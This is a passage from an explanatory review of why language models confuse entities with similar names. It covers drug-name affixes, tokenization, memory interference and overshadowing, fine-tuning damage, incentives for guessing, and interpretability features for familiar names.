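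If models rely on the endings of drug names, they should also do worse with names that lack those endings. Gallifant et al. found that swapping brand and generic names lowered models' exam scores, possibly in part because brand names seldom carry an affix that marks the drug's class.

### Where the affix acts inside the model

*Activation patching* tests whether a particular part of a model's internal calculation causes its answer. The researcher first asks the model about dimicillin and saves the vectors it computes at each layer. The researcher then asks the same question about dimiglimto, but replaces one of the model's vectors with the saved one from the same layer and position. If the class definition becomes more probable, the saved vector carried information about the ending. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where that information is.

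Mo and colleagues did this for 168 cases covering 56 affixes, and OLMo and Qwen gave similar maps. In roughly layers 2 to 10, the effect was strongest at the last token of the drug's name. In later layers, it was strongest at the last token of the whole prompt, where the model produces its answer. The models therefore seem to incorporate the ending into their representation of the name in early layers and pass the result along in later ones. The early peak is unsurprising, since the affix comes at the end of the name. The much weaker effect of restoring the distinctive part instead of the affix is more informative.

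The maps also support the division into categories. For affix-dependent drugs, restoring the ending made the right answer more likely by about as much as restoring the full name did, while for holistic drugs, restoring the full name had a larger effect than restoring the ending.

The researchers then found a single direction in OLMo's layer 8, a pattern of changes to the vector, that controlled whether the model accepted an invented drug. They tested it on 150 invented names not used to find it. Pushing the vector one way shifted OLMo's answers toward "non-existent drug" for 84% of the names it had confidently accepted, and pushing it the other way shifted them toward the class definition for 76% of the names it had confidently rejected. A random direction had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the ending causes the answers about invented drugs. The researchers did not test whether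 the same adjustment would stop OLMo from confusing antazoline with naphazoline, and it might make the model reject real but unfamiliar drugs.

Saved versions of OLMo from different stages of training show that the model learned to classify drugs by the endings of their names before it learned to classify the drugs it recognizes only by their full names. This fits the idea that a model learns the general character of a group first, and the explanation based on a shortage of text depends on that idea.

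### People whose names look like minerals

Adomite is a real surname, but it looks like the name of a mineral because it ends in "-ite" and is one letter away from the mineral adamite. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 human names that are a single edit away from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, bacterium or mineral. They put each name into short passages that would make sense whether the name belonged to a person or to the other kind of thing, such as one beginning "I am currently searching for Adomite". They asked 12 language models to list any personal information in the passage, including people's names. The table gives the percentage of names that four of the models identified as people's names, with common American first names for comparison.

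| Model | Near a syndrome | Near a bacterium | Near a mineral | Common first names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97 | 93 | 58 | 100 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 91 | 61 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 82 | 71 | 12 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 49 | 10 | 98 |

Names that resemble minerals were by far the hardest of the three types. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often mistook a person's name for the kind of thing it resembled. GPT-4o left 84% of the mineral-like names off its list, as expected if it took a name like Adomite for a mineral, since minerals are not personal information. But DeepSeek R1 labeled 30% of these names as organizations, which their resemblance to minerals doesn't explain.

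A more serious weakness of the comparison is that some of the gap may be due to rarity. The common first names are names like Mary and James, while the others are mostly rare, and the researchers did not include equally rare names that resemble nothing else. For names spelled like a bacterium's, models generally did better when Google returned more results for the name, as one would expect if rarity mattered. For names spelled like a mineral's, the benefit was slight, and it reversed among the most common names.

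The passages were also hard for people. Shown some of the names that models often got wrong, 204 volunteers recognized only 33% of the mineral-like names and 77% of the bacteria-like ones as human. Newer models have improved, with Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash identifying 92% to 93% of the names across all five groups, compared with 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The test extends the evidence on affixes beyond drugs by suggesting that spelling can affect what kind of thing a model takes a name to refer to. But it can't separate the effect of "-ite" from the effect of adamite in particular. This matters for confusable pairs because an ending indicates only a class, and in a swap error the model confuses a name with one specific similar name.

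### Do awkward cuts do damage?

One possible cause is the tokenizer, which can split a word into pieces unrelated to its meaning. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, receives "antibiotics" as "ant", "ib", "iot" and "ics". In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) tested whether such splits go along with wrong answers. They devised several penalties for split words, and the most successful used the model's own predictions. They subtracted the probability the model gave each piece from 1, then averaged the results over the word. They doubled this average for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. If a common noun is split into two pieces with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, the average is (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45, and the penalty is 0.90.

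They ran four open models on seven tasks, from classifying questions to writing code. With the best versions of this penalty, wrong answers had significantly higher penalties than right ones in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Simply counting the split words gave a significant result in 12. Of the seven tasks, factual questions about geography are the most relevant here. Three of the models showed a clear effect on these questions, but Llama did not. By the simple count, the questions Llama answered correctly tended to have more split words than those it got wrong.

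Even the positive results are hard to interpret. The penalty is high when the model gives a word a low probability, and rare words get low probabilities however the tokenizer splits them. Tokenizers also tend to keep common words whole, so the words they split are usually the rarer ones in a question. A link between split words and mistakes could therefore arise because the training data contains too little text about those words. Pawar and colleagues describe tokenization as "a weak cause" and point out that models also make errors when no word is split.

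In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of splitting a word from the effect of its rarity. Tokenizers usually rank candidate tokens and keep those above a cutoff, such as the first 32,000. Candidates just above and just below the cutoff are very similar, but the tokenizer splits only those below it. By comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated that a model with 850 million parameters gives a string about 2.7 times the probability if it is a single token. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, the factor reached 17. Splitting a word therefore has its own effect on how readily a model produces the word, but not on what the model has learned about the thing it names. Splitting could conceivably lead a model to favor one of two similar names when choosing which to write, though the study did not test confusable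 pairs.

Other experiments directly changed how text is split into pieces, and most found that models can handle the change. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) tested models on text split in ways that were absent from their training. The models could still interpret the text, and stronger models generally handled it better. Splitting text into single characters improved results on some tasks that involve manipulating letters.

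*Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) compares two similar models, one trained with an ordinary tokenizer and the other with a tokenizer that splits words into meaningful parts, such as "nephro" for kidney. The paper concludes that the choice of tokenizer made little difference to how well the models found medical terms and linked them to a reference list. Both models were of an older type that labels text instead of writing it. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. Splitting words into meaningful parts helped a model recognize names at only one of the three levels of splitting.

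Splitting a name into fewer tokens doesn't reliably help either. In *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), models had to match names written in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, to the same entities in Latin script. Tokenizers split the Devanagari names into about three times as many tokens. Automatic conversion to Latin letters reduced the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 for one model, but didn't reliably improve performance. Using the established Latin spellings did restore performance, because those forms were familiar.

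Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found the opposite pattern when they asked models to pick out place names in Arabic text. The models did worst on names that the tokenizer had left whole, and improved as the number of pieces grew. This is probably because tokenizers reserve single tokens for frequent strings, and many frequent Arabic strings are also ordinary words. One of the place names, for example, also means "proposed". The models did worst of all on single-token names that had another meaning, because they receive the same token whether the text refers to the town or to the ordinary word. Keeping a name whole therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will recognize it, though it would be wrong to conclude that splitting protects a name.

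Mo and colleagues come closest to testing this directly for drug names. They measured how far each tokenizer's splits fell from the true boundary between the distinctive part and the affix, and whether the tokenizer split the name into too many pieces. Neither measure was significantly associated with the affix score in any of the three models, on either test. Models evidently recognize "-cillin" even when the tokenizer splits it. Because Meditron derives from Qwen, the result probably covers only two different tokenizers. The study also measured reliance on the ending rather than swap errors, so it doesn't show whether two drugs are easier to confuse when their names share tokens.

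The ending "-dralazine" marks a small family of blood pressure drugs that includes hydralazine but not hydroxyzine. A model that reads affixes well should therefore keep the two apart, even though the same reliance on affixes misleads it about antazoline. If a model still confuses them, their shared tokens might be responsible, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect this for drug names. The notation chemists use for molecules may differ. A fair test would use pairs of names that are equally close in spelling and equally common in the training text, and check whether models more often confuse the pairs that share more tokens.

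## Third explanation: similar entities interfere in the model's memory

The third explanation is that a model stores facts about similar entities in overlapping form, so a question about hydralazine also retrieves part of what it stored about hydroxyzine. The model could then describe the wrong drug even if it had read plenty about both. This would explain errors that a shortage of text cannot, such as the nonexistent reference that combined details of famous papers. There is good evidence that stored facts interfere with one another, but most of it comes from artificial data, and little of it concerns real entities with similar names.

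### How facts share the same parameters

A language model adds everything it learns to the same parameters. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe recall with a simplified model, the associative memory. Each name has a vector, its *key*, and each stored fact links a key to an answer. When a question contains a name, every stored fact supports its own answer in proportion to the overlap between its key and the key in the question. In simplified form:

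score of an answer = sum of (strength of fact × overlap of its key with the question's key)

The sum covers all stored facts with that answer, and "strength" is how firmly training has established a fact. We calculate the overlap of two keys by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products.

Suppose the key for hydroxyzine is (1, 0) and the key for hydralazine is (0.8, 0.6). Each key has an overlap of 1 with itself, and the two overlap by 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The memory links hydroxyzine to "itching" and hydralazine, with a strength of 1, to "blood pressure". A question about hydralazine then produces these scores:

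| Overlap of the keys | Strength of the hydroxyzine fact | "Blood pressure" | "Itching" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.15 |

In the second row, the memory gives the wrong answer even though the hydralazine fact is as strong as before. In general, the wrong answer wins when the overlap, multiplied by the ratio of the other drug's fact strength to the correct drug's, exceeds 1. With an overlap of 0.8, the hydroxyzine fact wins if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the hydralazine fact, but with an overlap of 0.1 it must be more than ten times as strong. The second row's memory doesn't make the reverse error, because a question about hydroxyzine would give "itching" a score of 1.5 and "blood pressure" only 0.8.

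A model could avoid this interference by giving every entity a key at right angles to all the others, with an overlap of 0, but a vector with 4,096 entries allows only 4,096 such directions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains that the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of entries. Models can therefore represent far more things than their vectors have entries, with small overlaps between them, which researchers call *superposition*. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) put the typical overlap between two random directions at about 1/√N for vectors with N entries. For 4,096 entries that is 1/64, or 0.016, which is harmless for one pair but can add up over many facts.

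The keys of similar things overlap much more than random directions do, because a model benefits from giving them similar vectors. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) gives the example of "Paris is capital of France" and "Lyon is city in France". Storing these close together lets a model apply what it has learned about France to both cities, but when it recalls one fact, it also partly recalls the other. This interference is probably weaker in a real model than in the associative memory, because a real model has dozens of layers that can magnify a small difference between two keys.

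### When a common fact displaces a rare one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When they asked OLMo-7B for outstanding male nurses, its list included a woman because the model responded to "nurses" but did not apply the condition "male". They counted 112,177 mentions of female nurses in the model's training text and 5,124 of male nurses.

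In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), much the same group divided such prompts into shared and distinctive tokens. For example, "Happy New" should be completed with "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". The prompts share "Happy", while "New" and "Groundhog" are distinctive. If a model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the common phrase has overshadowed the rare one. If the same question were asked about hydralazine and hydroxyzine, the shared tokens would be the rest of the question and any token that both names contain.

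The researchers trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens, so that they controlled exactly what each model had read. They then measured how often a rare prompt drew the common answer, and divided this by how often the common prompt did. If a model gives the common answer to 45% of the rare prompts and 90% of the common ones, the relative error rate R is 50%. They varied three things: the number of common statements per rare one (P), the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinctive tokens (L), and the number of parameters in the model (S). In each case, R rose in a straight line with the logarithm:

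R = α log(P / P₀), R = β log(L / L₀), R = γ log(S / S₀)

The Greek letters and the values marked ₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate, whether P goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. This can hold only over a limited range, because the error rate eventually reaches its ceiling.

The group also used the law to predict error rates in models with up to 13 billion parameters after further training on ordinary sentences. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the true rate, so for a true rate of 50% they would be off by about 4 percentage points. This is a good result for a formula fitted to random tokens, although the test sentences had the same artificial structure.

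That structure matters for confusable pairs. In one set with a ratio of 5 to 1, five different events had the location "Dubai" and a sixth had "Istanbul", so the rare answer belonged to the one exception in a group. This resembles the case of temocillin, an injected drug in a class that patients mostly take by mouth. It is less like the case of hydralazine and hydroxyzine, where any overshadowing would come from one particular drug.

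The researchers count "singer" as one distinctive token among seven in the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", so L is 7. If the law applied to drug names, a question with a long description of a patient should cause more mix-ups than a short one, because the name makes up less of the prompt. The only evidence from a large commercial model is one example, in which GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, and 50% when the question included a long description of the experiment.

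Another of the group's examples is close to a swap error between similar names. Asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. (The author it should have named first is Yi Tay.)

### Whether larger models overshadow more

The claim about model size is the weakest part of the law. The 2024 paper gives error rates for random-token statements in nine models, five of them from the Pythia family. The table shows the error rates for four of the nine.

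| Model | Parameters | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

The effect of frequency is clear in every row. The effect of size is much less clear within the Pythia family, where the average over the four ratios rose only from 77% to 82% as model size increased more than seventeenfold. The gap between Pythia and models such as Llama 2 is larger, but they differ in more than size.

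Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall facts better. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked 8,913 of the results against databases. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(a × log(parameters) + b × log(publications on the topic) + c)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. Smith and colleagues compare recall to picking out a signal against noise, where more text about a topic strengthens the signal and more parameters reduce the noise from overlapping facts. Their formula is consistent with this idea but does not prove it, because they did not check whether the wrong details in a reference came from similar papers.

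Both findings could be correct. Smith and colleagues scored everything a model recalled, while the overshadowing experiments covered only questions in which a common answer competes with a rare one. A larger model might make fewer errors overall and still choose the common answer more often in those cases. But the evidence for better recall covers a much wider range of model sizes and uses real facts, so the overshadowing law is not a good reason to expect more mix-ups from the largest current models.

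### Subtracting the common answer

If shared tokens push a model toward the common answer, a program could measure and remove that push. Zhang and colleagues do this with *contrastive decoding*, which compares the model's predictions for two versions of a prompt and requires no further training. Their method, CoDA, masks one token of the prompt at a time to find the distinctive token that the model is ignoring. It then subtracts each answer's log probability under the masked prompt from its log probability under the full prompt. The method therefore chooses the answer whose probability rises by the largest factor when the distinctive token is included.

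Suppose that, for a question about hydralazine, a model gives "itching" a probability of 0.50 and "blood pressure" 0.30. Masking the distinctive tokens of the name changes these to 0.60 and 0.10. The ratios are 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 for "itching" and 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 for "blood pressure", so the method picks "blood pressure". To avoid picking an absurd word that happens to have a high ratio, the method considers only words at least 1% as probable as the most likely word.

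The researchers tested CoDA on two open models from 2023. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the method.

| Test | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a proverb with an unusual word | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |
| Answering from a passage with an altered fact | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |
| Random-token statements | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |

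An earlier version of the method, in the 2024 paper, reduced errors by between 11.2% and 39.4%.

In the proverb and passage tests, the prompt contains the answer, so they measure whether a model follows its instructions or the text it is given. The other two tests are closer to measuring recall. The gains on those two suggest that the models had stored at least some of the rare facts, because subtraction cannot recover an answer that a model never learned.

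The method is also harder to apply to similar names. If hydroxyzine interferes because both names begin with the same token, a program must mask only the tokens that differ, because masking the whole name would also remove the shared token that causes the interference, leaving nothing useful to subtract. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not fully reveal. The researchers did not test it on drugs or other specialist names.

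### Similar facts and similar names

The overshadowing experiments mostly used small models that are now several generations old. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested newer models on pairs of scientists with similar careers. For each pair, they wrote a description that fitted both people, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked the model to choose between them. In the paper's example, the description would suit either Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, except that it says the person did not come up with special relativity. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers to 2,925 such questions.

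| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Gemini's low error rates may owe something to its part in writing the questions.

The researchers also asked the models about the deciding fact for each scientist separately. Depending on the model and setting, between 36% and 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight combinations of model and setting. The models could therefore follow the wording of the questions, including a "not", but often failed to use facts they could recall separately.

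These errors look like interference, but the models did not generally favor the more famous scientist. The wrong choice was the better-known person in 61% of the questions, and every model did better on those than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, for example, made errors on 8.2% of them and on 13.5% of the rest. This is evidence against a simple version of overshadowing in which models choose the more common entity. Overshadowing could still depend on the strength of each particular fact, as it does in the associative memory, because a famous scientist can have little-known awards and posts.

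The researchers removed the scientists' names before measuring how similar the scientists were, so their test shows confusion between people with similar biographies, whatever their names. In an earlier study, *ALCUNA*, Yin, Huang and Wan (2023) separated the similarity of names from the similarity of properties. They invented 3,554 organisms by altering the properties of real ones, and made up names by altering real names, such as "Alcuna" from "alpaca" and "vicuna". They then gave models a description of each invented organism and asked questions about it, including some for which the real "parent" organism would suggest a different answer.

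To test the effect of names, researchers gave invented organisms with the same properties either a random string of letters or the name of the parent (the organism they were based on) with one letter changed. The similar names led to more confusion, but the researchers describe the effect as "not very large". ChatGLM-6B scored 41.6% with similar names and 43.2% with random ones. Similar properties caused more confusion than similar names in the three small models tested, whose scores fell as the invented organism became more like its parent. ChatGPT was almost unaffected by similar properties.

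Adding a description of the parent to the prompt lowered ChatGLM's score from 41.4% to 24.7%, while a description of an unrelated organism lowered it to 35.0%. For Alpaca-7B, each description lowered the score by about two points, so the parent description did not have a larger effect in every model.

*ALCUNA* provides early evidence that a model's stored facts about one entity can interfere with its answers about a similar one. But its prompts included the correct facts, which makes the task easier than recalling two similar drugs from memory. Similar names had only a small effect in this test, and could have a larger one when the prompt gives the model only the name.

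### Learning new names damages old facts

Kaplan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the form of a name matters. They studied *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of text. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B to answer simple questions, such as which country a place is in, using 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other familiar facts, left out of the training, first rose to 93% as it learned the format of the questions, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When the training included only familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so learning new facts had caused the loss.

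The researchers considered three hypotheses. If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer even when it doesn't know the fact, all unfamiliar facts should do similar damage. If new facts use up limited storage, the damage should grow with their number, whatever the names look like. If new facts disturb stored ones with overlapping keys, facts about entities whose names resemble familiar ones should do the most damage.

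To distinguish these, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two intermediate sets had name-like forms with one or two tokens replaced by pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured the cosine similarity (the overlap of two vectors after scaling both to length 1) between the model's vectors for these names and its vectors for real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

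| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on familiar facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

After learning a million new facts perfectly, the model lost 39 points when the places had name-like labels and no more than about 4 when they had random identifiers. This difference is hard to explain if the main problem is limited storage or a general habit of answering. Replacing the countries in the answers with invented ones made little difference, so the damage depended on the place names and hardly at all on the answers.

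The associative memory predicts this pattern. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the change to its parameters also raises the score of "Greece" for every other place, in proportion to the overlap between that place's key and Bergadena's. Milan's key overlaps a good deal with Bergadena's, so after enough such changes "Greece" can outscore "Italy" for Milan. Facts that the model recalled only under some wordings of a question fell by about 21 points, while firmly established facts fell by 13. Facts about rare drugs may well be of this more fragile kind.

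However, the experiment did not measure swap errors, because the researchers counted any wrong answer about Milan as a loss. Their similarity figures are averages over many cities, so they do not show that Bergadena interferes more with Bergamo, which shares a token with it, than with Oslo. The name-like forms also made the model treat the places as cities, so the overlap could come from the type of entity as much as from the spelling.

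### A remedy for fine-tuning

The same researchers greatly reduced the damage with *self-distillation*. They first trained the model for one pass on familiar facts and kept a frozen copy of it as a "teacher". They then taught it the new facts while penalizing it for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

total loss = loss on the training text + λ × divergence from the teacher's predictions

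Here λ is the weight of the penalty, which the researchers set to 1. In the experiment with real facts, the loss of familiar facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning. In a more realistic test with 15,000 examples of instructions and responses, self-distillation reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

Limiting how far the parameters themselves could move worked much less well. The penalty still worked when it covered only the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability at each step, but it had no effect when it covered 76 random tokens. This fits the interference hypothesis, because the most likely tokens include the competing answers, such as other countries.

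These results come from fine-tuning models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and they may not carry over to pretraining, the long initial training from which a model gets most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning adds a block of new facts without returning to most of the old ones, so nothing corrects the interference. In pretraining, text about hydralazine and hydroxyzine arrives mixed together, and each new passage about either drug gives the model another chance to learn to tell them apart. The results apply more directly to fine-tuning a model on newly approved drugs, whose names often share affixes with those of older drugs.

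### The argument that confusion is unavoidable

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Price of Meaning*, arguing that any memory organized by meaning must confuse items with similar meanings. They support this with a theorem and experiments on five kinds of memory, including a language model's parameters.

The theorem rests on five assumptions. First, the memory recalls items using only a score that rises with the overlap between the question and each stored item. Second, relevance depends only on meaning. Third, the memory represents items as well as a limited amount of information allows. Fourth, the items spread over a space with few dimensions, so another item has some chance of falling in any neighborhood, however small. Fifth, some false items lie close to a weighted average of true ones.

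The researchers use the first and fourth assumptions to derive how forgetting grows with the size of the memory. If each new item has a probability p of landing in a fact's neighborhood, the chance that the fact survives n new items is about e^(−pn). If p is 1 in 1,000, the fact has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 new items and a less than 1% chance of surviving 5,000. This calculation treats a fact as lost once a new item lands in its neighborhood, but in the first row of the hydralazine example, the memory gave the right answer even though the two keys had an overlap of 0.8. The calculation also leaves out that training can strengthen a fact or move its key away from a neighbor's.

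Under the fifth assumption, if a question gives ampicillin a score of 0.8 and amoxicillin 0.9, an invented drug whose vector lies exactly halfway between theirs scores 0.85. Any cutoff that accepts both real drugs therefore also accepts the invented one. This argument holds for a single score, but a language model passes its vectors through many further steps that need not preserve such averages.

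The researchers' claim does not cover memories that keep an exact record or use a separate checker. In their tests, a language model read lists of related words that left out the word linking them, such as a list about sleep without the word "sleep". The model never claimed that the missing word was on the list, because it could check the list in its prompt. A memory that compared only meanings made this error 58% of the time.

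The paper reports that a language model's accuracy falls from 100% to 11.3% as the number of similar facts increases, but this result comes from comparing different questions, not from an experiment that added similar facts. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B the roughly 14,000 questions that Mallen and colleagues built from Wikidata. They used a separate program to count the Wikipedia sentences with a cosine similarity above 0.4 to each question, then grouped the questions by that count. Accuracy was 100% for questions with fewer than 50 similar sentences, 25.7% for 50 to 200, 17.0% for 200 to 500, and 11.3% for more than 1,000.

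The paper gives no figure for the group between 500 and 1,000 and does not report how many questions each group contained. The much larger GPT-3 answered only about 35% of the questions correctly, so the first group's perfect score is surprising, and that group may have been very small. Without it, the score falls from 25.7% to 11.3%. The researchers also did not control for the popularity of the entities or the type of question. Questions about film directors, for example, may have many neighbors and be hard for other reasons. The paper describes the neighbors as facts in the model's training text, but the researchers counted them in a sample of 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. They also declare a financial interest in a company, Dynamis Labs.

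The broad conclusion therefore does not follow for language models. The theorem shows that a memory that relies only on similarity, and meets the other assumptions, cannot remove every confusion between neighbors. The researchers say that it does not determine how large the effect is, and the accuracy figures do not provide an estimate either. A model could meet all the theorem's assumptions and confuse hydralazine with hydroxyzine only once in a million answers.

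## Fourth explanation: the model answers when it should say it does not know

According to the fourth explanation, a gap in a model's knowledge becomes a mix-up only because the model guesses. A model that has read almost nothing about temocillin could reply that it doesn't know the drug instead of describing amoxicillin. That reply would be unhelpful, but it would not be a swap error.

### Why pretraining produces guesses

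Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace such answers first to pretraining and then to the way developers grade finished models.

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues a text in whatever way its training text makes likely. The researchers prove that producing true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a statement is true. Any base model can act as a judge if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. If nothing in the training text would let a judge separate true birthdays from false ones, the model must also produce false ones. In simplified form:

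model's error rate ≥ 2 × its error rate as a judge − corrections

The corrections are small when each question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model is *calibrated*, meaning roughly that 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right.

For facts that follow no pattern, the researchers derive a minimum error rate from this. The minimum is approximately the share of statements in the training text that give a fact found nowhere else in it. Suppose a text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. The share is 20%, the formula's corrections subtract about 2 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated base model should get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of this result that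 left out questions and "I don't know" replies.

Alan Turing found that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably never appear at all. A base model can only guess those, so these errors are not caused by the model forgetting what it has read only once.

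The theorem is less informative about drugs, partly because facts about drugs follow patterns. For example, "-cillin" indicates a penicillin. One of the corrections also lowers the minimum by 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. This correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, for birthdays, but it is 20 points when there are ten possible wrong answers, which cancels the whole minimum in the example. If the only choice is whether patients swallow or inject temocillin, there is one wrong answer and the theorem sets no minimum.

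### When a guess pays

A base model's guessing does not have to continue after *post-training*, the further training that turns it into an assistant. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward it. They reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

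Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score = p − k × (1 − p)

With no penalty, the expected score from answering is p, so even a wild guess does better than declining. Suppose a model is 60% sure that hydralazine treats high blood pressure. With a penalty of 1 point, answering is still better than declining, because the expected score is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. With a penalty of 3 points, the expected score is 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60, so the model should decline. The table gives the expected score from answering at four levels of confidence.

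| Probability of being right | No penalty | 1-point penalty | 3-point penalty | 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A tester who wants models to answer only above a confidence of t can set the penalty for a wrong answer at t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, though the paper gives 2 by mistake. The researchers want existing tests to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in each question. Some exams already penalize wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine.

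The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that the tests reward guessing. The researchers did not train a model under the new rule to see whether it would guess less. The rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate, and post-training can make that confidence less accurate. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. If interference from hydroxyzine made a model 95% sure that hydralazine treats itching, it would give that answer even with a 9-point penalty for errors.

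### A signal for familiar names

A model can decline when it should only if its internal calculations reflect that it lacks the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million *features*, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They used the approximation to form hypotheses, then tested them by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

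One of the questions researchers gave the model was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about that name. When it was continuing a text, it answered "pickleball", but as an assistant it replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names make these features more active.

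Features specific to Michael Jordan, the basketball player, activated features that represent known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The same mechanism can fail without the researchers interfering. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. It had already declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The features evidently respond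 to a familiar name even when the model lacks the particular fact requested.

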